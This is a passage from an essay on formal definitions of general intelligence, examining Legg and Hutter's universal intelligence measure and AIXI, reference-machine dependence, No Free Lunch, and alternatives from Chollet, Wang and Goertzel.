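The formula counts only reward, so an agent that pursues another goal will score badly however intelligent it is. Bill Hibbard gives a reason for this restriction in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). If each agent judged its own success, the measure would favour agents that rated everything highly.

An agent could also be very good at getting as little reward as possible. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes such an agent as AIXI's "twin sister." This agent has the lowest possible score, but getting that score takes exactly as much skill as getting the highest, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r would turn the agent into AIXI.

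Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, study this problem by letting rewards range from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image with rewards and punishments swapped. They prove that we can choose a reference machine on which an environment and its mirror image have the same complexity, and therefore the same weight. Suppose an agent always presses the left button. If one environment gives a reward of 0.3 for this, its mirror image gives −0.3, and the two cancel out. Any agent that ignores rewards therefore scores exactly zero, while one that seeks punishment can score below zero.

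We could ignore the sign of an agent's score and measure only its distance from zero. This would fit the orthogonality thesis better, since it gives credit to an agent that wants punishment. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as answering every question right. They regard both versions as valid, with the signed score measuring performance and the unsigned score measuring how consistently an agent can push its reward to an extreme.

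But both versions would give zero to a brilliant machine that cared only about making paperclips and ignored the reward signal, the same score as the machine that always presses the left button. Legg and Hutter say that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This doesn't apply to the paperclip machine, because the factories it built would make its intelligence obvious.

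A better reply is that Υ measures what an agent achieves when it tries to get reward, just as an exam measures what students know only if they try to pass. We could then define a system's intelligence as the score it would get if it tried to get reward. This definition seems reasonable for a person, who can decide to pursue the reward, but less clearly so for a machine whose goal is built into everything it does, because giving it a different goal might mean building a different machine.

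### Agents that are part of the world

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment can affect the agent only by sending it observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. A real robot is inside its environment, and if it drops its own processor in a sink, it will stop choosing actions. AIXI cannot represent this possibility because it is defined on the assumption that nothing in the environment can change how it chooses.

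Orseau and Ring put the agent into the environment in two stages. In the first, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program and memory. No single agent can then do best in every environment in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its program and gives it no reward, while giving every other agent the maximum. In the second, the environment also runs the agent's program, so the agent gets only as much computing time as the environment provides.

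They illustrate the second stage with a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, as in John Conway's Game of Life. The agent is a pattern of cells, part of which is its "heart." Other patterns drift across the grid and can destroy the heart, so the best agent is the initial pattern whose heart is expected to last longest. It might have to learn a lot about its surroundings to avoid being hit.

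This is more realistic, but it gives up some of the independence from humans that made Υ attractive. Someone has to choose the agent's purpose, which in this example is survival. Orseau and Ring also need to limit the length of the agent's initial program, and suggest the number of bits that "we, as programmers, are ready to use." Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the most extreme version is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions.

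Wyeth and Hutter try a smaller change, in which AIXI predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. They prove that this can fail even in an environment where the reward is 1 whenever the agent chooses 1 and 0 whenever it chooses 0. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule. A small correction to the probabilities lets it learn any environment that doesn't involve chance. Even without this correction, the failure may never happen in practice, since the proof uses the worst possible sequence of actions and the agent might not choose it.

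Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a fuller theory, also with Hutter. Their agents consider whole universes that contain the agent, and give more weight to simpler ones. An ordinary AIXI can't do this correctly because it considers only computable environments and isn't computable itself, so no environment it considers contains an AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues widen the range of environments using a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Agents with access to the oracle can predict one another without an endless loop of predictions about each other's predictions.

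The difference matters when an agent meets its own copy. Suppose two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. They get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the copy is a fixed part of the environment, so defecting always earns 0.2 more than cooperating. But if both programs reason this way, both defect and get 0.2 each. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe treat their own choice as evidence about what their copy will choose, so they cooperate and get 0.6 each.

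Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate for this reason. A measure of intelligence for agents inside the world might therefore have to take a side, whereas Υ avoids the dispute by keeping the agent outside. The objection shows that the range of environments should be wider than Legg and Hutter made it, but it gives us no reason to abandon the idea of success across a wide range. The theory by Meulemans and colleagues widens the range without referring to human tasks.

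### Where is AGI on the scale?

Legg and Joel Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), consider it an advantage that Υ is continuous, unlike the Turing test, which a machine either passes or fails. A continuous measure can show gradual progress, but saying that AGI has arrived requires a cut-off, and Υ doesn't have one.

A cut-off at some fraction of AIXI's score, such as half, would not mention humans, but it would be arbitrary and might not require much generality. In the example with three environments, a perfect agent would score about 0.31, and an agent that succeeded only in the simplest environment would score 0.25, about 80% of the maximum.

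A natural threshold, like the one in computing, would be better. Given enough memory, a machine either can imitate every other computer or it can't, so nobody has to pick a number. The formula for Υ doesn't identify a similar point at which an agent becomes able to learn in almost any environment. If there were one, it would be a good place to start using the term "AGI."

The remaining option is to use the human score. Legg and Hutter doubt that this score is very high. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses. They therefore wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might have more universal intelligence than people. A person's score might also depend on the format of the observations. Most people can solve a small maze when they see it from above, but would struggle if they received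 it as a stream of digits.

If a simple learning program outscored people, it would count as AGI under a cut-off set at the human score, even if it could never hold a conversation or do science. Many people would take this as proof that Υ doesn't measure general intelligence. Legg and Hutter could reply that we overrate ourselves because we spend our lives in the environments that suit us. Neither side can settle this by calculating the human score, since Υ isn't computable.

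Genewein and colleagues use the scale without relying on exact scores. They place three kinds of system on it:

| Kind of system | How they describe it |
|---|---|
| AGI | Roughly as intelligent as one person, performing at the human median on most cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Better than large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do |
| Universal AI | AIXI, the theoretical maximum |

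They argue that they don't need precise thresholds because their subject is the path from AGI to ASI, which only requires a large difference between the two. That is reasonable for their purpose, but only the top of the scale is defined without humans. Humans set the level for both AGI and ASI and also supply the tasks, since being at the median on most cognitive tasks is different from having the same Υ as a median person. If people are as specialised as Legg and Hutter suspect, a machine could match them at human tasks and still score much higher or lower across all computable environments.

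Genewein and colleagues also suggest that anyone who finds the range of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest," or give those tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many results about AIXI, and either change would make the whole measure depend on human interests.

Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that human performance is a difficult standard to use because it changes with people's tools. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the task. To prevent this, they compare AGI with individual people today, and ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years, using only the technology of 2010. This keeps the standard constant, but applying it requires knowing what humans were able to do in 2010.

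## Does the ranking of agents depend on how environments are weighted?

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its complexity, which depends on the reference machine. In the example with three environments, the generalist scored about 0.238 and the specialist about 0.001. On another reference machine, the same environments could have complexities of 10, 4 and 2 bits instead of 2, 4 and 10. The only environment where the specialist does well would then be the simplest, so the specialist would score 0.25. The generalist would score 0.0008, 0.0375 and 0.025, or about 0.063 in total. The ranking would reverse even though both agents behave as before.

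Reference machines can differ like this because each has its own set of short programs. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. An ordinary universal machine can be modified so that the one-bit program 0 prints a particular string of a million random bits, and any program that starts with 1 runs as it would on the ordinary machine without the 1. The modified machine is still universal, and all the old programs are only one bit longer, but the complexity of the random string falls from about a million bits to one.

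The length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other limits how much an object's complexity can change, but the ranking of agents can change within that limit. Each added bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, and a change of only eight bits in two of the environments was enough to reverse the ranking. The limit usually allows much larger changes, because a program that makes one ordinary programming language imitate another usually takes thousands of bits.

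### A machine that favours doing nothing

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show how bad a choice of reference machine can be. They take any policy that a computer could carry out, such as always doing nothing, and describe an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent deviates, it gets a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell." They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment almost all of the weight.

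Suppose AIXI uses such a machine and starts with a 99% probability that acting leads to hell. Even if acting would otherwise earn the maximum reward of 1, its expected value is only about 0.01. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more. An agent that does nothing makes the same observations whether or not hell exists, so the probability of hell stays at 99% and AIXI never discovers its mistake. Leike and Hutter call these starting probabilities a *dogmatic prior*.

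They prove three results, each of which holds for any margin ε, however small:

- If we measure intelligence on one machine, an AIXI that uses a badly chosen different machine can score within ε of the lowest possible score.
- For every AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores at most ε while some other agents score at least 1 − ε.
- For every computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores within ε of the highest possible score.

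The result about every AIXI can be proved by giving nearly all the weight to an environment in which that AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter use a version of Υ that discounts later rewards, but this proof also works for the original version.

### Comparing agents without weights

Pareto optimality compares agents without weighting environments. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the criterion can't rank policies there. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to be a point in its favour, therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy in that setting.

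For example, compare a good learner with an agent that always presses the left button. Suppose the learner presses the right button in round 5 after some series of observations. A computer could simulate an environment that produces exactly those observations, then gives the maximum reward to any agent that presses left in round 5 and nothing to any agent that presses right. The agent that always presses left does better in this environment, so the learner doesn't match or beat it in every environment. The same argument works for any two agents that ever act differently.

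*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses two other ways to choose between options without weighting the possibilities. *Maximin* ranks options by their worst outcome. *Minimax regret* ranks them by their largest regret, the gap between an option's result and the best possible result in the same circumstances.

Neither the worst outcome nor the worst regret distinguishes agents if every computable environment is possible. Some environments always give a reward of 0, so every agent has the same worst outcome. For regret, imagine a safe with a keypad of the digits 0 to 9 that gives a reward of 1 only if the first 20 key presses are the right code. For any agent, there is some code that it would enter with a probability of at most 1 in 10²⁰, so its regret is almost 1 in the environment with that code. Longer codes bring the regret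 as close to 1 as we like, for both AIXI and an agent that does nothing.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, finds a standard that only some agents meet, whatever the reference machine. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if it eventually learns to act optimally in every environment. AIXI doesn't meet this standard, but an agent can meet a version of it by repeatedly choosing a possible environment at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acting for a while as if that environment were real. Such an agent would sometimes act as if hell didn't exist, even if it considered that unlikely, and so learn whether it does.

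However, this standard ignores everything that happens in any finite period, so an agent could waste its first million years and still meet it. It also encourages reckless behavior that does not seem very intelligent. The agent has to explore every trap in case there is something valuable inside, and once it is stuck, all its actions are equally bad and therefore count as optimal. We therefore seem to need weights to compare agents over all computable environments.

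### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Changing the reference machine affects Solomonoff's predictor much less. If a badly chosen machine adds 20 bits to the complexity of the true rule behind a sequence, it adds at most about 20 bits to the predictor's total loss, however long the sequence is. The predictor observes each next symbol regardless of what it predicted, so it gets evidence against any false rule whose predictions differ from those of the true rule.

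An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy but may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it guesses correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI will follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. It may be able to predict the other bits, but it assigns a high probability to never getting any reward again if it uses those predictions.

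A measure of predictive ability would still depend somewhat on the machine. If one imperfect predictor is better at weather and another at music, changing the weights could change which scores higher. But an ideal predictor for one machine is at most a fixed number of bits worse than ideal on another, while an AIXI for one machine can be almost the worst possible agent on another.

### Looking for a better machine

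An obvious fix is to require the reference machine to be small. This would exclude Müller's modified machine, whose design must include a million random bits. But it might not exclude a machine that favours doing nothing, since "reward 0 forever after any action" is a very short rule.

Another proposal is to choose a standard machine and allow only reference machines that can imitate it, and be imitated by it, with a short program. This excludes some bad choices. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent has two buttons and cares only about the first m rounds. Every program for the reference machine starts with m bits that specify the rounds in which the buttons swap functions. Every list of swaps has the same weight, so every sequence of button presses does equally well on average, and all agents get the same score. If m is a million, this machine is excluded because it needs a million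 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one.

The machine that favours doing nothing passes the requirement much more easily. With ε = 0.01, it needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. To imitate it in return, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, the policy and ε, all of which can be short. Leike also points out that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

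We could also require the machine to treat rewards and punishments symmetrically, as Alexander and Hutter proposed. Doing nothing would then always score zero. But a symmetric machine could still give nearly all the weight to one environment and its mirror image. Suppose the first reward in that environment is positive, and pressing left earns high rewards from then on. In the mirror image, the first reward is negative, and pressing right earns high rewards. An agent that could only press left after a positive first reward and right after a negative one would get almost the highest possible score.

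Müller tried to find a natural machine without starting from a standard one, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. If the modified machine is fed random bits, it has a 50% chance of reading a 1 first, after which it behaves exactly like the ordinary machine. The ordinary machine would need about a million particular bits to start behaving like the modified one. Müller therefore considered a random walk in which each new bit can turn one universal machine into another. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each machine, that share would measure how natural the machine was.

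Müller proved that no stable shares exist for the set of all machines. In some endless chains of machines, each machine is almost certain to turn into the next, so the walk can leave and never return. Stable shares exist for some smaller sets, but someone has to choose the set. If one set has stable shares, so does the set we get by systematically renaming the outputs.

Renaming is a problem even in physics. To describe the state of a gas as a string of bits, we could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two strings could have different complexities. Müller concludes that no approach can completely remove the dependence on the machine. The proof covers only the random walk, but the argument about renaming seems to apply to any measure of complexity based on program length.

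### No free lunch

If no weighting is natural, we might try giving every problem the same weight. David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem, published in 1997, shows why this fails. Averaged over all possible problems of a given kind, every method does equally well. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state a version for classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to label new ones. If there are k possible labels and every way of assigning them is equally likely, every program has the same expected error rate on new examples:

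expected error rate = (k − 1)/k

With ten possible labels, as in reading handwritten digits, every program would get 90% of new examples wrong on average, however many examples it had already seen, because the labels it had seen would give no information about the rest, as with the last 24 mushrooms.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against Legg and Hutter's definition. They also make the point in terms of energy, arguing that an agent spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will do better at its own task.

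The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's weights because they favour simple environments. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this kind of preference, arguing that the theorem's assumption "seems absurd when applied to any real world situations." The argument about energy has a similar weakness, because it assumes that tasks have nothing in common. An agent that learns arithmetic once can use it in many tasks without using more energy to relearn it. A specialist may still be better at its own task, even if another agent is more general.

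One method can do better than another only if the weights favour problems with some structure. Under some unequal weightings, every method still does equally well. Lattimore and Hutter prove that Solomonoff's weights favour structure in this way for yes-or-no questions. Their proof uses a program that answers "yes" to the remaining questions if every answer so far has been "yes." It beats guessing because "always yes" is such a simple rule that it keeps a fixed share of the weight, however many questions there are. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage over guessing may be tiny.

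Lattimore and Hutter also give an example in which a preference for simplicity misleads. Each number from 0 to 15 is written as four binary digits and labelled with its first digit. A program that sees only the numbers from 0 to 7 sees only the label 0, so the simplest rule is "always 0," which is wrong for every number from 8 to 15. A program that sees a random selection will probably find the right rule. This matters for agents because their actions partly determine which examples they see. Lattimore and Hutter say only that the theory is more complex when actions affect later observations.

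The theorem therefore shows that any useful general measure of intelligence has to favour some problems over others, but it doesn't rule out such a measure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests that Solomonoff's method assumes only that some structure exists, without specifying what type. This claim is a little too strong, because the reference machine determines which structures have short descriptions.

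### Is a simple world more likely?

Dominitz and Manski, both economists, reject the preference for simplicity itself. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and point out that simple particles combine to form planets, plants and societies.

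Legg and Hutter can answer the complaint about vagueness, since Kolmogorov complexity is exact once we choose a machine. The example of planets and plants isn't very damaging either, because a short program can produce complicated results. But these answers don't show that environments with short programs are more likely.

Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable if the weights are probabilities. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and there are infinitely many environments but only finitely many with descriptions shorter than any given length. Environments above some level of complexity must therefore have very little weight in total. But this doesn't justify halving the weight for every extra bit, because most of the weight could still go to environments whose descriptions are about a million bits long, and almost none to simpler ones.

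Dominitz and Manski's main subject is missing data, which shows how a simple hypothesis can go wrong. Suppose half the people polled respond, and 60% of them support a proposal. The simplest assumption is that the other half have the same views, so overall support is 60%. But if none of the nonrespondents support the proposal, overall support is 30%, and if all of them do, it is 80%. Polling more people in the same way won't narrow this range if half of them still don't respond. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has a similar problem, since while it does nothing, it gets no evidence about what would happen if it acted.

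Dominitz and Manski would rather consider the whole range of realistic possibilities than rely on one simple assumption. Legg and Hutter consider every possibility, but when there is no evidence to correct their weights, the weights can have an effect similar to choosing a single hypothesis. Dominitz and Manski's approach requires someone to decide which possibilities are realistic, and they admit that this replaces one vague term with another.

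### General relative to what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that specifies how likely each task is, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources. Majumdar lists nine requirements, including breadth, transfer of learning between tasks, and robustness. Breadth requires a system to succeed with high probability at a task drawn from the distribution.

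Generality depends on the distribution of tasks, because a system that does well at one task and badly at another looks competent under a distribution that contains only the first and useless under one that contains only the second. Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being AGI, but this is true only of a system that is already close to the threshold. If breadth requires success on 95% of tasks, a system that succeeds at every task in the original distribution will still pass after we replace up to 5% of the distribution with tasks it can't do.

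Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify a distribution. The argument shows that the choice of distribution is part of what "general" means, but not that Legg and Hutter's measure is incoherent, since their measure specifies a distribution once we choose a reference machine.

Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. If some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others don't, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever print a 7. Majumdar infers that an AI can't reliably certify that it or its successors are AGI, so any plan for self-improvement that depends on such certification won't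 work.

Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, including those that run forever. Majumdar's systems have limited time and memory, so if the set of tasks were finite, we could in principle test a system on all of them. Even where the theorem does apply, it rules out only a method that works for every system, and we could still prove that a particular system qualifies. The result also limits tests for AGI rather than definitions of it.

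### One scale or many?

A deeper objection to Υ is that we shouldn't add up scores from different environments at all. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes *realists*, who think intelligence is a single capacity that we can measure in any system, from *pluralists*, who think there are many kinds of intelligence with no common measure. It interprets the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula as a realist assumption that environments are comparable.

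One example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. In a forest, an animal that remembered landmarks would do much better than the ant. A realist can say that both animals are solving the same problem of finding a good route, and we can compare how well they solve it. A pluralist will reply that people invented this description, and that the ant and the forest animal face different problems.

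Pluralism treats every way of coping with an environment as a kind of intelligence and holds that these kinds can't be compared. This is a serious problem, because every surviving species is then intelligent in its own way, and we can't even say that a person is more intelligent than a bacterium. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the word "intelligent" would no longer distinguish anything.

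But we can add up scores without believing that they measure a single capacity. A decathlon, for example, combines running, jumping and throwing. Its scoring tables convert each result into points, and different tables can produce a different winner. In 1984 Daley Thompson won the Olympic decathlon without beating Jürgen Hingsen's world record. When officials introduced new tables, they recalculated both scores and Thompson's was higher. Υ could be useful in the same way as a decathlon score. However, the organisers of a decathlon can choose tables that suit their sport, while a definition of general intelligence needs some other reason for its weights.

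### Whose environments?

We might weight environments by how often agents actually encounter them. This would favour bacteria rather than humans, since bacteria vastly outnumber all other agents on Earth, and finding sugar would count for far more than doing mathematics. If we counted only the environments of intelligent agents, we would need to know which agents were intelligent before we could define intelligence.

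Weighting environments by simplicity avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to anyone's surroundings. We could pick a small universal machine that someone designed for other reasons, write it into the definition, and apply the formula without using any fact about humans. The choice of machine would be arbitrary, like the length of a metre, but changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas redefining the metre never changes which of two people is taller.

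We could reduce this arbitrariness by ranking one agent above another only if it scores higher on every machine below a certain size. Some pairs of agents would then have no ranking, which might satisfy a moderate pluralist. But the size limit would have to be low enough to exclude machines that favour doing nothing, or we could not rank a good learner above an agent that never acts. We would be excluding those machines because we already think doing nothing isn't intelligent.

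Using human judgment in this way is less of a concession than using human tasks, because any definition has to give the right answer in clear cases, such as an agent that never does anything. But clear cases rule out only the worst machines. When two reasonable machines rank two capable agents differently, we need another reason to prefer one machine, and the most obvious is that its simple environments are more like the ones we care about.

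## Can general intelligence be defined as efficient learning or adaptation?

The choice of environments might matter less if we measured how efficiently an agent learns instead of how much it achieves. Skill at chess is of little use outside chess, but an agent that learns one unfamiliar game quickly will often learn another quickly too.

Skill can also be a misleading guide to intelligence. Suppose two students both get 90% in a chemistry exam, one after reading the textbook once and the other after memorising the answers to 500 past papers. The first student would probably do better if the examiners changed the questions. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, describes a similar problem in AI. Developers can make a system skilled by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system can generalise by itself.

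### Skill and what it cost

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a definition that takes the cost of a skill into account. ARC Prize quotes it as making intelligence a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks," with respect to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. For one task and one course of training, the main part of Chollet's formula is

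w × D / (P + E)

- w is the value placed on reaching a required level of skill at the task.
- D, the *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of the solution that goes beyond the simplest rule that fits the training.
- P, the system's *priors*, is the share of the solution that it contains before training.
- E, its *experience*, is the amount of relevant new information that the training offers it, relative to the length of the solution.

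Chollet measures D, P and E by the length of programs, as in Kolmogorov complexity. He defines a system's intelligence as the average result over all the tasks in the scope and all the courses of training that would give it the required skill.

Suppose the shortest program that plays a new card game well enough is 1,000 bits long. A lesson covers only some of the situations in the game, and the simplest rule that fits the lesson would need another 500 bits to become a full solution, so D is 0.5. Two systems start with 100 useful bits each. One reaches the required skill after a single lesson, which offers it 400 bits of new information. The other takes in nothing until its sixth attempt at the same lesson, so the lesson offers it 400 new bits six times. A third system already contains the whole solution because a programmer wrote it in. If w is 1, their scores are:

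| System | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 |
| Pre-programmed player | 1 | 0 | 0.5/1 = 0.5 |

All three play equally well, but the fast learner scores five times as much as the slow one. The third result is awkward because the pre-programmed player has learned nothing, yet it outscores a system that can learn. The natural remedy is to include only tasks that the developers did not anticipate, and ARC Prize includes this condition when it explains the definition. The pre-programmed player would then fail to reach the required skill and score nothing.

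*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. For example, an eighty-year-old mathematician might be slow to learn a new card game but still prove difficult theorems. Chollet could reply that each theorem is a new task and that the mathematician needs very little new experience to prove it. But Chollet's formula would count fifty years of mathematical knowledge as priors and lower the mathematician's score for it. That makes sense for measuring how well someone acquires knowledge, but we usually also call people intelligent for using their knowledge well.

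### Does Chollet's formula need humans?

Chollet recommends a human-centred scope of tasks. He thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Because human intelligence is also the kind we know best and want machines to have, he argues that researchers "should benchmark progress specifically against human intelligence," a statement that Goldfeder and colleagues quote and reject. He also wants the systems we compare to start with similar knowledge, so he designed the first ARC test around knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after. This includes knowing that objects persist, that some things act to reach goals, and how to count small numbers.

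The formula needs neither of these choices. We could apply it to octopuses with a scope that included opening unfamiliar shells, and count whatever an octopus knows at birth as its priors. The definition allows for different priors by dividing by them. Human-like priors are still useful in a test. Nobody can calculate P exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program, but we can compare two systems without calculating it if they start with the same knowledge.

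The scope and the values are harder to do without. Chollet's formula gives no result until someone has chosen which tasks to average over, what level of skill each one requires and how much it is worth. The threshold for AGI can also depend on humans. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, so the threshold would still be a human one even if we applied the formula to tasks that had no connection to humans.

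### Not enough knowledge, not enough time

Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), includes a shortage of knowledge and time in the definition itself. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has since 1995 defined intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources." What counts as insufficient depends on the problems the system has to deal with. Wang breaks the condition down into three requirements:

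- The system is *finite*, so it has to manage its limited speed and memory.
- It works in *real time*, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless.
- It is *open*, so it has to cope with tasks and information of any content, as long as they come in a form it can take in.

A hotel receptionist works under all these conditions. Guests arrive while the phone is ringing, and one may ask where to buy food for a snake. The receptionist has no complete procedure for this and no time to think of every shop in town, but can still make a reasonable suggestion and remember how it turned out. An ordinary list-sorting program, by contrast, has a complete procedure and enough time to carry it out, so Wang concludes that it has no intelligence, however useful it is. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, called instinct in animals and computation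 in computers.

Under this definition, intelligence depends on how a system responds to its experience, so an intelligent response can fail. If a shopkeeper orders extra umbrellas after three wet summers and the fourth is dry, the order was still adaptive because it was reasonable given the past. That seems right, since bad luck doesn't make anyone less intelligent. But *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as we do when we call animals and human experts intelligent. Wang's own wording sometimes gives success a role, as when *A General Theory of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability of a system to "achieve its goals" with insufficient knowledge and resources.

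Systems are difficult to rank without some measure of success. Wang says that one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganising it in more complicated ways or adapting more efficiently. But a system could be ahead in one of these respects and behind in another, and the definition doesn't specify how to combine them.

Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation does avoid relying on humans. Wang takes the human mind as the most typical example of intelligence, but argues that a definition based on features peculiar to humans would only define human intelligence. On this view, we should recognise an intelligent alien by whether it can adapt, whatever else it is like. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) similarly defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments with limited resources "according to certain principles." Xu leaves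 those principles open because researchers disagree about them, which makes the definition easier to accept but less informative.

### Do resource limits belong in a definition?

Legg and Hutter discuss Wang's definition along with three others that mention limited resources, and call the addition "either superfluous, or wrong." They suggest that the other three may only be stating a limit that every real system has, so the word "wrong" seems to be aimed at Wang's. They argue that if someone discovered a new kind of computer, vastly more powerful than any we have, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had plenty of resources.

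Wang replies that every test of intelligence has a time limit, even if nobody states it. People also don't usually think it is intelligent to solve a problem by considering every possibility and picking the best, which is essentially what AIXI does. For example, a laptop can examine all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses almost instantly and never lose. On Wang's definition, the laptop needs no intelligence to do this, but a child who works out how to avoid losing does, even if both make the same moves.

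Wang also answers the example of the powerful computer. Whether resources are sufficient depends on the tasks a system faces, and a computer a billion times faster than today's would still not have time to examine every possible game of chess. It would have to learn which moves were worth considering, so it could be intelligent. The definition would exclude only a machine with enough knowledge and time for every task it could ever meet, which nobody is likely to build.

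Legg and Hutter still disagree with Wang about AIXI, which has unlimited computing time. Legg and Hutter count it as the most intelligent agent possible, while Wang would say that a system with unlimited resources doesn't need intelligence. I think each view is right about a different question, since Legg and Hutter measure what an agent would achieve, while Wang describes a way of coping with limited resources that any real agent needs.

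Wang also objects, less convincingly, that in Legg and Hutter's framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. The rule that determines how a computable environment responds is fixed, but the responses can depend on everything the agent has done. For example, an agent could dam a river one day and cross the riverbed on foot the next.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) agrees with Wang that intelligence should never be separated from finite energy, time and memory. It defines intelligence as a limited system's capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness. A huge random table has plenty of structure but isn't intelligent, because its structure is useless. But whether structure is useful depends on the environment, and the definition requires only "a range of environments" without saying which.

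As a compromise, Legg and Hutter suggest treating efficiency as a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computation. An agent's intelligence would then not depend on its resources, but we could still prefer a design that achieved the same intelligence with fewer resources.

### Weights for a particular setting

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines both quantities. The first, *pragmatic general intelligence*, is a version of Legg and Hutter's measure in which the weights can come from a particular setting. In a simplified form, the pragmatic general intelligence of an agent π is

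Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g), summed over environments μ and goals g

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves the goal. The second quantity, *efficient* pragmatic general intelligence, also divides performance by the computing resources the agent used.

Suppose 80% of the goals that come up in a harbour involve boats and 20% involve paperwork, while in a business district the proportions are reversed. One agent is good with boats and the other with paperwork:

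| Agent | Success with boats | Success with paperwork | Score in the harbour | Score in the business district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Clerk | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Ignoring computation, the sailor is more intelligent in the harbour and the clerk is more intelligent in the business district. If the sailor uses 10 units of computation for every goal and the clerk uses 2, their efficient scores in the harbour are 0.076 and 0.24, so the clerk scores higher in both places.

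Dividing by resources can give high scores to agents that do very little. A trivial program with a success rate of 0.01 that used a thousandth of a unit of computation would have an efficient score of 10, beating both the sailor and the clerk. This is a good reason to keep two measures, as Goertzel does, and not to treat the efficient one by itself as a definition of intelligence.

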